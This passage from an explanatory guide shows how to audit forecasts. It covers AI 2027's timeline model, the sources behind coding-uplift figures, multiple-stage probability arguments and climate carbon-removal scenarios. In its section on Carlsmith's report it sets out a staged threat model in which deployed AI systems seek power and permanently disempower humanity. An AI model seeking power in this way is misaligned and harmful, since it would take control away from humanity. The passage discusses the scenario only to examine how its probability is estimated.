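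The project also argues that infinite horizons follow from the definition. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on everything people can do, however long it takes, has no limit on the length of task it can do, so its 80% horizon is infinite. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must go from minutes to infinity in a finite time, which an exponential curve never does. METR's researchers made the same argument in their original paper. titotal replied that a task of infinite length makes no sense, and that even a thousand-year horizon would describe an extraordinarily powerful system. The project answers that titotal is treating the horizon as a measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty, when METR defined it relative to people.

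The AI Futures Project seems to be right about the definition. But its argument assumes that the AI arrives at some finite date, so it can't also be evidence for when the AI arrives. A horizon that doubles every seven months until 2045 and then shoots upwards would also satisfy the definition. The project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but considers an earlier bend more likely.

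The project expects an earlier bend because longer tasks require different kinds of added skill. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error-correction that the shorter projects already needed, so progress should spread easily from one length to the next. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. Later evidence supports the project on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress on these is already superexponential, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can carry on indefinitely. Redwood says poor judgment still holds AIs back on many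 other tasks.

None of this gives 10%. The AI Futures Project admits that it spent little time comparing functions before publishing and chose a simple one. Lifland later used his own coding experience to estimate how much easier each doubling is than the last, and got a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks and about 30% between weeks and years. No constant percentage fits those estimates, and a curve that uses one bends too early and then not sharply enough. He still used a constant percentage, with a median of 8%, because he found nothing better that was equally simple and because 30% fitted the past badly. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* model, keeps the bend as an adjustable input, which is the input Kwa found decisive.

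### Six curves

titotal drew six curves that could all be said to fit METR's measurements, given a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for SC.

| Curve | Reasoning behind it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster superexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
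| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's median values, plus AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast doubling of 2024–2025 continues at a steady rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration | A simple curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off after another year or two | never | never |

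titotal endorses none of these, and neither were they meant to be equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog. It maintains that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

That defence is sound but incomplete. If the choice of curve moves the date from 2026 to never, the functional form is a decisive input and belongs on the reviewer's list, even though it isn't in a table of parameters. *AI 2027*'s model represents this choice with weights on the three kinds of growth, and those weights are judgments. The labels on the kinds of growth make the weights harder to assess, because the model speeds up research in every run as AI improves, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially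 in calendar time. The project has since added a note explaining this.

The curves can be checked as their predicted dates pass. Mid-2026 has passed, and in August 2026 the project's forecasters still placed the comparable Automated Coder milestone in the future. This counts against either the top two rows or Jurkovic's threshold, since AIs might reach a six-week horizon without being superhuman coders.

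### Multiplying stages

A risk model's conclusion can be hidden in its number of steps. The best-known example in AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split the event into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

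| Stage | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would do so but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
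| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on these figures. Low-end values at every stage gave about 1%, and high-end values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also treated the 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six stages, and would have added a percentage point or two to account for this.

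In May 2022, Joseph Carlsmith added a note to "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" saying that his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. The note gives no new values for the stages. Small changes are enough to double the original figure. If the first five stages become 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and the last stays at 95%, the product is 10%. No stage has moved by more than 11 points, and a reader who accepted 40% for one of them would have trouble objecting to 46%. Someone who wants 2.5% can get there just as easily by lowering each stage a little.

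This effect grows with the number of stages. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Few people could say whether their confidence in some future event is 80% or 90%, but over ten stages that difference changes the answer by more than a factor of three.

Yudkowsky named this kind of argument in *The multiple stage fallacy*. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

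Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of many stages. First, people fail to condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened, and even those who know they should don't adjust far enough. If Trump has won the early primaries, the forecaster's whole picture of Trump was wrong, and the later stages should look much easier. Second, people forget that an outcome can come about by other routes. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen it. An encyclopedia-style entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, criticises Silver more narrowly. His low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but he was wrong in what he implied about the last two stages once Trump had passed the others.

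Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. He cited a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Each of his estimates did assume that the earlier steps had gone well, as a footnote said. The alternative routes people suggested to him all seemed far less likely than the main one. He wasn't a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being properly surprised, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

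In defense of the method, Kaufman notes that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Breaking a project into steps also protects against the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating what can go wrong. One weakness of the sales comparison is that a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Kaufman thought it would take many more examples than Yudkowsky's two to settle whether the method helps or hurts.

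### What the dispute means for Carlsmith's 5%

Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith had foreseen some of it and included a three-stage version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares called three stages an improvement, because someone who assigns 50% to every stage gets 12.5% with three stages and about 1.5% with six. Soares's own probabilities for the three stages were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

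Carlsmith replied that an argument for AI risk needs at least about three claims: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for unrelated reasons, so he saw nothing artificial in listing them separately, and he thought the same of his own six. But he agreed with Soares that if the first stages someone predicted come true, that person was probably right about other things too, which should raise the probabilities of the later stages. He suggested that the speed of AI progress and general civilisational incompetence might connect the stages.

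A list of stages doesn't force a low answer on someone willing to give each stage 95%, as the 77% shows. Six stages at 95% still give 74%. The method lowers the answers of people who hesitate to write anything above 80%, as careful people often do because they have read that forecasters tend to be overconfident. The bias therefore depends on who assigns the probabilities, so a reviewer can't simply add a standard correction.

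Agreement between people who use the same list of stages is weak support for the result. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's six stages without looking at the originals and got 3%. He later thought he had underrated the fourth stage and that 4% was nearer. This is some evidence that Carlsmith hadn't tuned the individual values to reach 5%, but it can't test the list, since Shah used the same one. Lifland raised this problem in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that Carlsmith asked how a catastrophe would come about, when he could have asked how the world would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing might bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates.

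*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the opposite error. A writer who wants a high probability, such as a campaigner for a pause in AI development, can list many separate routes to an outcome and give each a modest chance. A sceptic can just as easily get a low probability by adding stages. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each produce a 65% chance of disaster, but the true figure can be much lower if the routes overlap or all depend on one shared assumption.

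### Scenarios that have to meet a target

In climate modelling, the model's structure sometimes determines part of the answer by design. Modellers often want to know how the world could limit warming to 2°C. They give an economic model that target and have it search for the cheapest set of energy sources and emissions cuts that meets it. Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so the target works like a fixed budget for emissions.

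Suppose the remaining carbon budget is 1,000 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall steadily to zero over 50 years, starting now, they total 1,000 billion. If they stay level for ten years and then fall over 50, they total 1,400 billion, and the world must remove 400 billion tonnes from the air to stay within the same budget. Many models can do this through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The 400 billion is the difference between emissions and the budget, and isn't based on evidence about how fast people could build such an industry.

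In 2016 the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticized this reliance on carbon removal in a *Science* article called *The Trouble with Negative Emissions*. They pointed out that the models typically assume energy crops on one to two times the area of India, though the technology had hardly been tried, and they called depending on it an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". A year earlier, Anderson had found that of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale carbon removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which hadn't happened.

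Two further design choices increase the removals. Most of these scenarios limited warming only in 2100, so a model could overshoot the carbon budget and remove the excess later. Modellers also discounted future costs, usually at about 5% a year, which made removals late in the century look cheap. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found in 2019 that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than halved the overshoot. A critic who argued only about the price of carbon removal would miss both choices.

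Modellers took much of this seriously. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues called in 2017 for an open discussion of negative emissions. A year later they published routes to 1.5°C in which lifestyle changes, faster electrification and cuts in other greenhouse gases greatly reduced, but didn't eliminate, the need for carbon removal. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues avoided negative-emissions technology altogether in 2018, but only by assuming the world would use about 40% less energy in 2050. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed in 2019 that scenarios set a limit on peak warming, so that heavy removal late in the century would become an explicit choice. In all of these alternatives, the target fixes the total mitigation required, and the modellers' assumptions change how it is achieved.

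These results are legitimate and useful as scenarios. They describe what meeting the target would take, and the large removals are themselves a finding, because they show how little of the carbon budget remains. But they mislead when a politician or journalist reads them as forecasts. The 344 scenarios out of 400 don't show that large-scale removal is likely, or even possible, and their 86% share isn't a probability. They also don't show that the world is on course for 2°C, since every one of them would have met the target whatever the world was doing. Without a target or a carbon price, the same models would include hardly any carbon removal, because nobody would pay for it.

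The AI Futures Project ran into a milder form of the same issue. To show the path in *AI 2027*, it plotted only the simulated runs that reached SC in March 2027. That is a fair way to illustrate the story, but because the runs were chosen for reaching SC that month, the plot is not evidence of how likely that month is.

### Testing the structure

The easiest test is to give one input an absurd value. The reviewer first writes down how the answer should respond, then runs the model. The nanosecond test worked this way, and the reviewer can also try the opposite extreme. Besides extending time horizons, Lifland and Jurkovic used a longer method, which Lifland trusted more. It uses the same growth curves up to a lower horizon threshold, then adds separate estimates for skills such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. With Lifland's central values, an AI that passed the horizon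 threshold today would still need 24.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace to become a superhuman coder. AI's help with research would shorten this, but no measurement of time horizons could. The reviewer should therefore spend as much time on those added months as on the horizon data.

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. titotal backcast the part of the *AI 2027* model that describes how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier was about 1.1 at the start of the forecast, meaning that AI tools made research 10% faster, but it fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that they had slowed research down. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% since 2022–2024. The AI Futures Project traced the conflict to a bug. Fixing it made the superexponential runs match METR's past measurements much better. The project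 called the improved fit partly luck, since it hadn't run a backcast before publishing.

The project also warns against giving backcasts too much weight. METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and the project doubts that a figure such as two seconds for GPT-3 (2020) means anything. A good backcast doesn't support a model calibrated to the same data, but a bad one is more informative because the modeller must then either find an error or explain why the future should differ from the past.

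More than one curve can pass a backcast, so the reviewer should also fit a rival with the same number of adjustable values. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, one of them a version of the *AI 2027* superexponential without AI's help with research. The two fit about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and the rival gives a few months. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either forecast, and the modeller needs another argument for her curve's shape, which the reviewer can then examine. If the curve levels off, the rival should have a different ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted such a curve to benchmark scores, though the final simulation didn't use the fit. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but every ceiling they tried was above the score that counted as success. With a ceiling just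 below that score, the curve would never have reached it.

A reader can test a chain of stages by splitting or merging them. Someone who gives a stage 50% and then splits it in two should give the halves probabilities that multiply to 50%, such as 71% each. If she gives each half 50%, her answer depends on the number of stages. Carlsmith's last three stages imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once the first three have happened, so a reader can merge them and ask whether she would say 25% if she lived in that world. Silver's forecast failed this check because it implied a 25% chance for Trump after four victories, and Silver wouldn't have given him that. Carlsmith's own merged figure was 20%, so merging lowered his estimate slightly, contrary to what Yudkowsky's criticism predicts. But Carlsmith acknowledged that he had grown used to thinking in six stages, and someone who had never seen them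 would provide a better check.

Soares also suggested listing the stages for the opposite outcome. Suppose a forecaster names six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and six that must all happen for humanity to avoid one, and gives each a 50% probability. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1.6% for each outcome. The two have to add up to 100%, so at least one list includes steps its outcome doesn't need or gives its steps probabilities that are far too low.

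## Tracing each number to its source

Once a reviewer knows which inputs and curves determine a forecast, she can ask where each came from. A number's provenance is the chain from the model back to a measurement or someone's judgement, and following it takes more patience than expertise.

### Following a number backwards

A reviewer starts with the code or the spreadsheet, because that is what produced the result. She finds the value there, finds the passage in the write-up that explains it, and looks for the same value in the source the modeller cites. If the value came from somewhere else, she keeps going until she reaches a person who measured something or made a guess. At each step she notes what changed, such as the unit, the date, the people studied or the width of the range.

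Suppose the toy forecast uses a gain of 1 order of magnitude a year, which its author attributes to recent trends, citing a review article. The review gives 0.5 a year for growth in computation and 0.3 to 0.7 for better algorithms. It took the range for algorithms from a study of chess programs. The forecast's 1 is therefore 0.5 plus the midpoint of a range for a different kind of software. Using the whole range gives a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 a year and an arrival date between 2032 and 2036. Each step was defensible, but the write-up gives only the 1 and the citation, so readers can't see the range or that it came from chess programs.

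As a number passes from its source to an argument, people often apply it to a different quantity or reduce a range to a single value. Sometimes the cited source doesn't contain the value, often because the modeller copied the citation from someone else's paper. Modellers also use the word "estimate" both for guesses and for values based on data, such as a count of hospital records. In public health, Lo Piano and colleagues found modellers using educated guesses for how common a disease is when they had no good data.

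Another problem is visible only when comparing several papers. Three forecasters may each cite a different article for the 0.5, and all three articles may rely on the same measurement. Their agreement is then no stronger evidence than that measurement alone, and an error in that measurement affects all three forecasts.

### The RE-Bench dates in *AI 2027*

The longer of the two methods behind *AI 2027* starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR uses to score AI agents. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human expert would score 1.5. To forecast when an AI would reach that score, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to past scores. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027.

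titotal looked for this date in the code and found that nothing there used the RE-Bench data. The date came from a variable called t_sat_ci, which each forecaster had set by hand. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Both forecasters' most likely dates were about half a year earlier than the curve's, and Jurkovic's fell outside its 80% interval altogether. Lifland's median was substantially later than the curve's.

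Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" the dates. The forecasters had good reason not to copy the dates directly from the curve, because they had guessed its ceiling, and when titotal used a fitting program to choose the ceiling instead, the result was a ceiling that AI had already nearly reached. But it is hard to check whether the curve "informed" the dates, because nobody can tell what dates the two forecasters would have chosen without it.

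titotal had originally called the write-up a clear falsehood, partly because it seemed to leave out the hand-set dates. They were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal had been looking at a later summary. titotal apologised for the charge but maintained that the write-up implied that the curve's output went into the model. That narrower complaint seems right, and Lifland agreed to fix the text. The correction is also a warning to reviewers to search the whole document before reporting that something is missing.

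The same method contains a less obvious break. It restarts the time-horizon forecast at the RE-Bench date with a doubling time of about 3 months, down from the 4.5 months used for the present, partly because doublings would be faster by then if growth was superexponential. The code applied the 3 months to every run, including those with a constant doubling time, where that reason doesn't apply. The shorter doubling time brought the forecast date forward.

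### A caption that didn't match the model

A graph in *AI 2027* plotted time horizons rising towards the superhuman coder. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model's superexponential runs used 10%. In the simple formula for those runs, the time horizon reaches Lifland's threshold after 37 months at 10% and after 28 months at 15%.

titotal asked the team about the graph for several weeks. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model hadn't produced it, and that it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. It plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when the right figure was 15, which the team corrected in later versions. It also left out METR's two earliest models, because the team considered their horizons too short to mean anything. The curve didn't follow the 15% rule either. Its doubling from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next took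 about a year, a drop of roughly a third.

The mismatch didn't affect the forecast's dates, since the simulation never used the 15%, but it did affect how people judged the forecast. Anyone persuaded by the close fit was looking at a curve that wasn't in the model. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called the curve the forecast's prediction, and Kokotajlo tweeted that a new model's result was consistent with the curve, though he said it was too early to tell.

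### Where the 2x comes from

Kokotajlo's three-input formula for the date of the Automated Coder (AC) starts from a present coding uplift of 2x. The AI Futures Project lists three sources for it: a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, an Anthropic staff survey with a mean of 4x, and a private estimate of 1.7x by Ryan Greenblatt.

The low figures come from an experiment that METR (2026) described in February. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. Each developer described a task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developer recorded the time it took. Across more than 800 tasks, 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time with AI. Ten who had taken part in an earlier study took 18% less. These time savings correspond to speedups of 1.04x and 1.2x.

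The range "1.04x to 1.2x" runs between the central estimates for two groups of developers, and the uncertainty around each estimate is much wider. METR's confidence intervals translate to about 0.92x to 1.18x for the new developers and 0.92x to 1.6x for the returning ones. The three-input formula fails at 0.92x because it takes the logarithm of the uplift minus 1, which is negative there.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and METR's account supports him. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who relied on AI. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. The data started in August 2025, a year before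 the forecast, and none of it came from engineers at AI companies.

The 4x appears in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Technical staff estimated their productivity with the model compared with having no AI. Anthropic described the answers as widely spread, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The forecast treats this figure as coding uplift, although the staff were estimating their productivity and do much besides coding.

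Other parts of the card suggest that such answers tend to be too high. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and Anthropic expected that number to fall after further questioning, as it had with the previous model. Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first reported.

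Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes three things the 4x could mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The first is that Anthropic would do equally well if its staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, which he calls serial labour acceleration. The 4x might instead mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is a weaker claim, because people take on tasks with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. Or it might mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is also weaker, because a larger staff is less useful than a faster one. Anthropic published neither the question nor the number of people who answered it.

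Anthropic's reasoning suggests it didn't mean the strongest version. It estimated that uplift would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of AI progress. Greenblatt calculates that a serial acceleration of about 5x would be enough. If he is right and Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast in his sense, the company would be close to a threshold it considers far away.

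The source of the 1.7x is private. The nearest public figures are in Greenblatt's April post, where he guessed, with low confidence, 1.55x for all work at Anthropic and 1.75x for research engineering. His private number covers all AI research labour, so the forecasters reasoned that the figure for coding alone should be higher.

Kokotajlo combined these sources by judgement and gave no weights. Simple averaging methods give slightly different answers. The geometric mean of the four figures is 1.7x, while combining METR's two figures into one first gives almost exactly 2x. Using 1.7x delays AC by less than three months, so the missing formula matters little here.

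### The other two inputs

The doubling time was derived in more steps than the 2x. Staff surveys at Anthropic put coding uplift at 1.25x and seven months later at 4x. The uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. With nothing else changed, that rate would put AC in the spring of 2027. The forecasters judged that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run capability trend, so they dated it as if it had arrived when the trend predicted. This spread the same 3.6 doublings over about a year, or 3.5 months each. Kokotajlo then moved to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

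Greenblatt's opinion therefore shaped two of the three inputs. If he underestimates how much AI helps, the estimate of present uplift is too low and the doubling time is probably too long, and both errors make the forecast date for AC later. A simulation that draws the two inputs independently would leave out this correlation and produce too narrow a spread of dates.

The uplift at AC has almost no chain of sources behind it. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x, which the forecasters lowered to 20x because the model doesn't account for AIs doing coding tasks less efficiently than people can. No company has reached AC, so the uplift can't be measured.

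Greenblatt's work also shows how a step in a calculation can be lost between one source and the next. His rule of thumb, that progress rises with the speed of researchers' work to the power of 0.55, covers only progress in algorithms. He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't speed up when researchers work faster. If the rule is applied to all AI progress, doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Accounting for the share from larger training runs raises that to about 5.3 times.

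### Newer measurements

An earlier edition of the forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed its estimate of current coding uplift "due to passage of time". That is a sensible reason to expect a higher number, but it doesn't determine how much higher.

Two METR studies from the first half of 2026 bear directly on the 2x figure. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time seven METR staff saved in January. The estimates range from 1.5x to 13x. The author considers them a soft upper bound, because people give AI the tasks it is good at and wouldn't have done all of them by hand.

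In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The same people gave median estimates of 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question, for how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of its findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

The table puts each figure into the three-input formula as the present uplift, with Kokotajlo's other medians unchanged. His own 2x gives 21 months.

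| Source | What the figure describes | Uplift | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, new developers | Time per task, open-source work | 1.04x | 44 |
| METR, returning developers | Time per task, open-source work | 1.2x | 33 |
| METR survey | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4x to 2x | 28 to 21 |
| Redwood Research | Guess for research engineering at Anthropic | 1.75x | 23 |
| METR survey | Speed of work, self-reported | 3x | 16 |
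| Anthropic survey | Productivity, self-reported | about 4x | 13 |
| METR transcripts | Time saved on tasks given to AI | 1.5x to 13x | 26 to 3 |

Rows from different studies measure somewhat different things, and none measures the formula's input, the speed-up of coders at a leading AI company. Still, 2x is in the middle of the rows' values. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, about 2.6x to 3.1x for researchers, suggests 2x may be somewhat low.

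METR's survey casts more doubt on the doubling time. Respondents put the value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The rise from 1.3x to 2x implies a doubling time of about 7 months, which would put AC in early 2029. The forecast rise to 2.5x implies about 20 months, which would put AC in late 2033. Respondents were estimating value, partly from memory, and people's guesses about next year are weak evidence. But the answers come from outside Anthropic, so they are a reason to test a longer doubling time than the company's surveys alone would suggest.

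### Checklists and scores

The statistician Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed sensitivity auditing, a list of seven rules for examining models that governments rely on. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) phrases the rules as questions. The table lists each rule with a point that applying it would raise about the AI forecasts.

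| Rule | A point it raises |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but a formula with three gives similar dates |
| Hunt for assumptions | The doubling time for superexponential runs went into every run |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | *AI 2027*'s model fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's error bars |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Lifland gave the 10% a range only after publication |
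| Aim for transparency | The code was public, so titotal could find the hand-set dates, but Greenblatt's 1.7x is private |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Coding uplift may be the wrong quantity to extrapolate |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Inputs that share a source should move together |

The rule about assumptions comes closest to tracing a number's source. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that modellers forget their own assumptions when they build a model over a long period, so asking them may not help. Their example for the rule about rhetoric is a set of global irrigation models with dozens of inputs. A simple regression on irrigated area reproduces the models' estimates of water use well, and a reviewer can trace its one input much faster than dozens.

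Lo Piano and colleagues point out that both sides of a dispute can use the rules. They see this as a strength, since opponents have to deal with each other's evidence. It also means a determined critic can find something to criticize under nearly every heading in any model, so the number of criticisms is weak evidence that a model is flawed.

NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) is an older scheme by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz for describing one number at a time. The assessment is a short verdict such as "conservative" or "optimistic", and the pedigree is a judgement of how good the process behind the number was. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* (van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) brought the method to a wider audience.

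A typical pedigree table scores each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria. Proxy is how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity wanted. Empirical basis ranges from speculation to a large sample of direct measurements. Method ranges from no discernible rigour to the best available practice. Validation is how well independent measurements confirm the value. Here is one way to score the uplift inputs.

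| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now, 2x | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Doubling time, 5 months | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Uplift at AC, 20x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The present uplift scores 2 for validation because several later figures fall on either side of it, though they measure related but different quantities. The doubling time scores 1 for empirical basis because it comes from a few surveys at one company, adjusted twice. Another reviewer might score any of these a point higher or lower. Lo Piano and colleagues consider the scores less important than the discussion needed to agree on them.

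Van der Sluijs and colleagues combine pedigree with sensitivity in a diagram that shows which weak numbers also have a strong effect on the result. The uplift at AC has by far the worst pedigree, but the date barely depends on it, so a reviewer can leave it until last. The doubling time scores a little better and has the strongest effect on the date, so it deserves most of her time.

### Records that modellers keep themselves

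This work would be easier if modellers recorded the chain as they went. Climate scientists have a format for this. In 2010, Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, asking authors to give a "traceable account" of each important finding. The account covers the kind, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, how far experts agree, and how these led to the stated level of confidence. Chapters of the US National Climate Assessment end with such accounts, which set out the evidence for each key message, the main uncertainties and gaps, and the reasons for the authors' confidence.

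The AI Futures Project's paragraph on the 2x is close to a traceable account. The project names its evidence, gives a reason to distrust the lowest figure, and says that one source is private. It doesn't state its confidence, how much weight it gave each source, or that no experiment has covered engineers inside an AI company.

UK government analysts keep assumptions logs. Their main guidance is the Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015. It followed a costly failure in 2012, when ministers had to cancel the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line because of mistakes in the Department for Transport's calculations. In one of these mistakes, a model gave correct figures in 2010 prices, but staff treated them as actual cash amounts and so understated the financial guarantee that bidders needed to provide.

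An assumptions log is a table with a row for each assumption, giving its value, source and date. Templates that government analysts use also have red, amber or green ratings for each assumption's quality and impact. An opinion with little evidence behind it is red for quality, and an assumption that would drastically change the output is red for impact. A row for t_sat_ci might have read "each forecaster's judgement, after looking at a logistic fit; not calculated from it". With that row, titotal would not have had to search for the source, and Lifland would not have faced the accusation.

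### Broken chains and intact ones

When a chain breaks, the number loses its source's support, but it may still be right. The link from METR's experiment to a 2026 uplift at Anthropic is very weak, yet 2x still looks reasonable compared with the later figures. To find out whether a break matters, the reviewer can rerun the model with the source's own value. Replacing Kokotajlo's 5 months with the surveys' raw 2 months would move AC forward by more than a year, whereas correcting the 15% caption to 10% changes no date.

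A break also doesn't reveal a motive. In the RE-Bench case, Jurkovic's hand-set dates were mostly earlier than the fitted curve, but Lifland's median was later, and someone steering towards 2027 would have had little reason to choose a later date. Haste and loose description explain the break at least as well as steering does.

Accurate citations can mislead just as badly as broken ones. A forecaster who wants AC in 2027 can quote Anthropic's 4x exactly and get September 2027 from the formula with Kokotajlo's other inputs. One who wants 2030 can quote METR's 1.04x just as accurately and get April 2030. A reviewer who only checked the citations would pass both. She also has to look for measurements the author left out and, if an earlier draft cited a different one, find out why it changed.

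## Comparing drafts, versions and sponsors

When a forecaster changes a number, the old one usually still exists somewhere, such as in a draft, a spreadsheet or an archived web page. Modellers often revise numbers, mostly for good reasons, as Ajeya Cotra did in 2022 when she moved her Bio Anchors median about ten years earlier. A reviewer who finds a changed value therefore has to work out why it changed, by checking whether new evidence arrived between the versions, whether the modeller had seen the output before revising the number, and whether other inputs moved at the same time.

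Suppose a first draft of the toy forecast has 8 orders of magnitude to go at 1 a year, which gives 2034. A new measurement then puts the rate at 2 a year, which should bring the date forward to 2030. The published version uses the new rate but also raises the requirement from 8 to 16, so the date is still 2034. If nobody learned anything new about the requirement, the modeller was probably protecting the date. Several small changes that all favour the same result need the same check.

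Changing an assumption after seeing a model's output is suspicious when no new evidence accompanies the change. Seeing the output first isn't suspicious by itself, because people run models while they build them. A modeller who can show that she settled a value before the first run can rule out back-solving.

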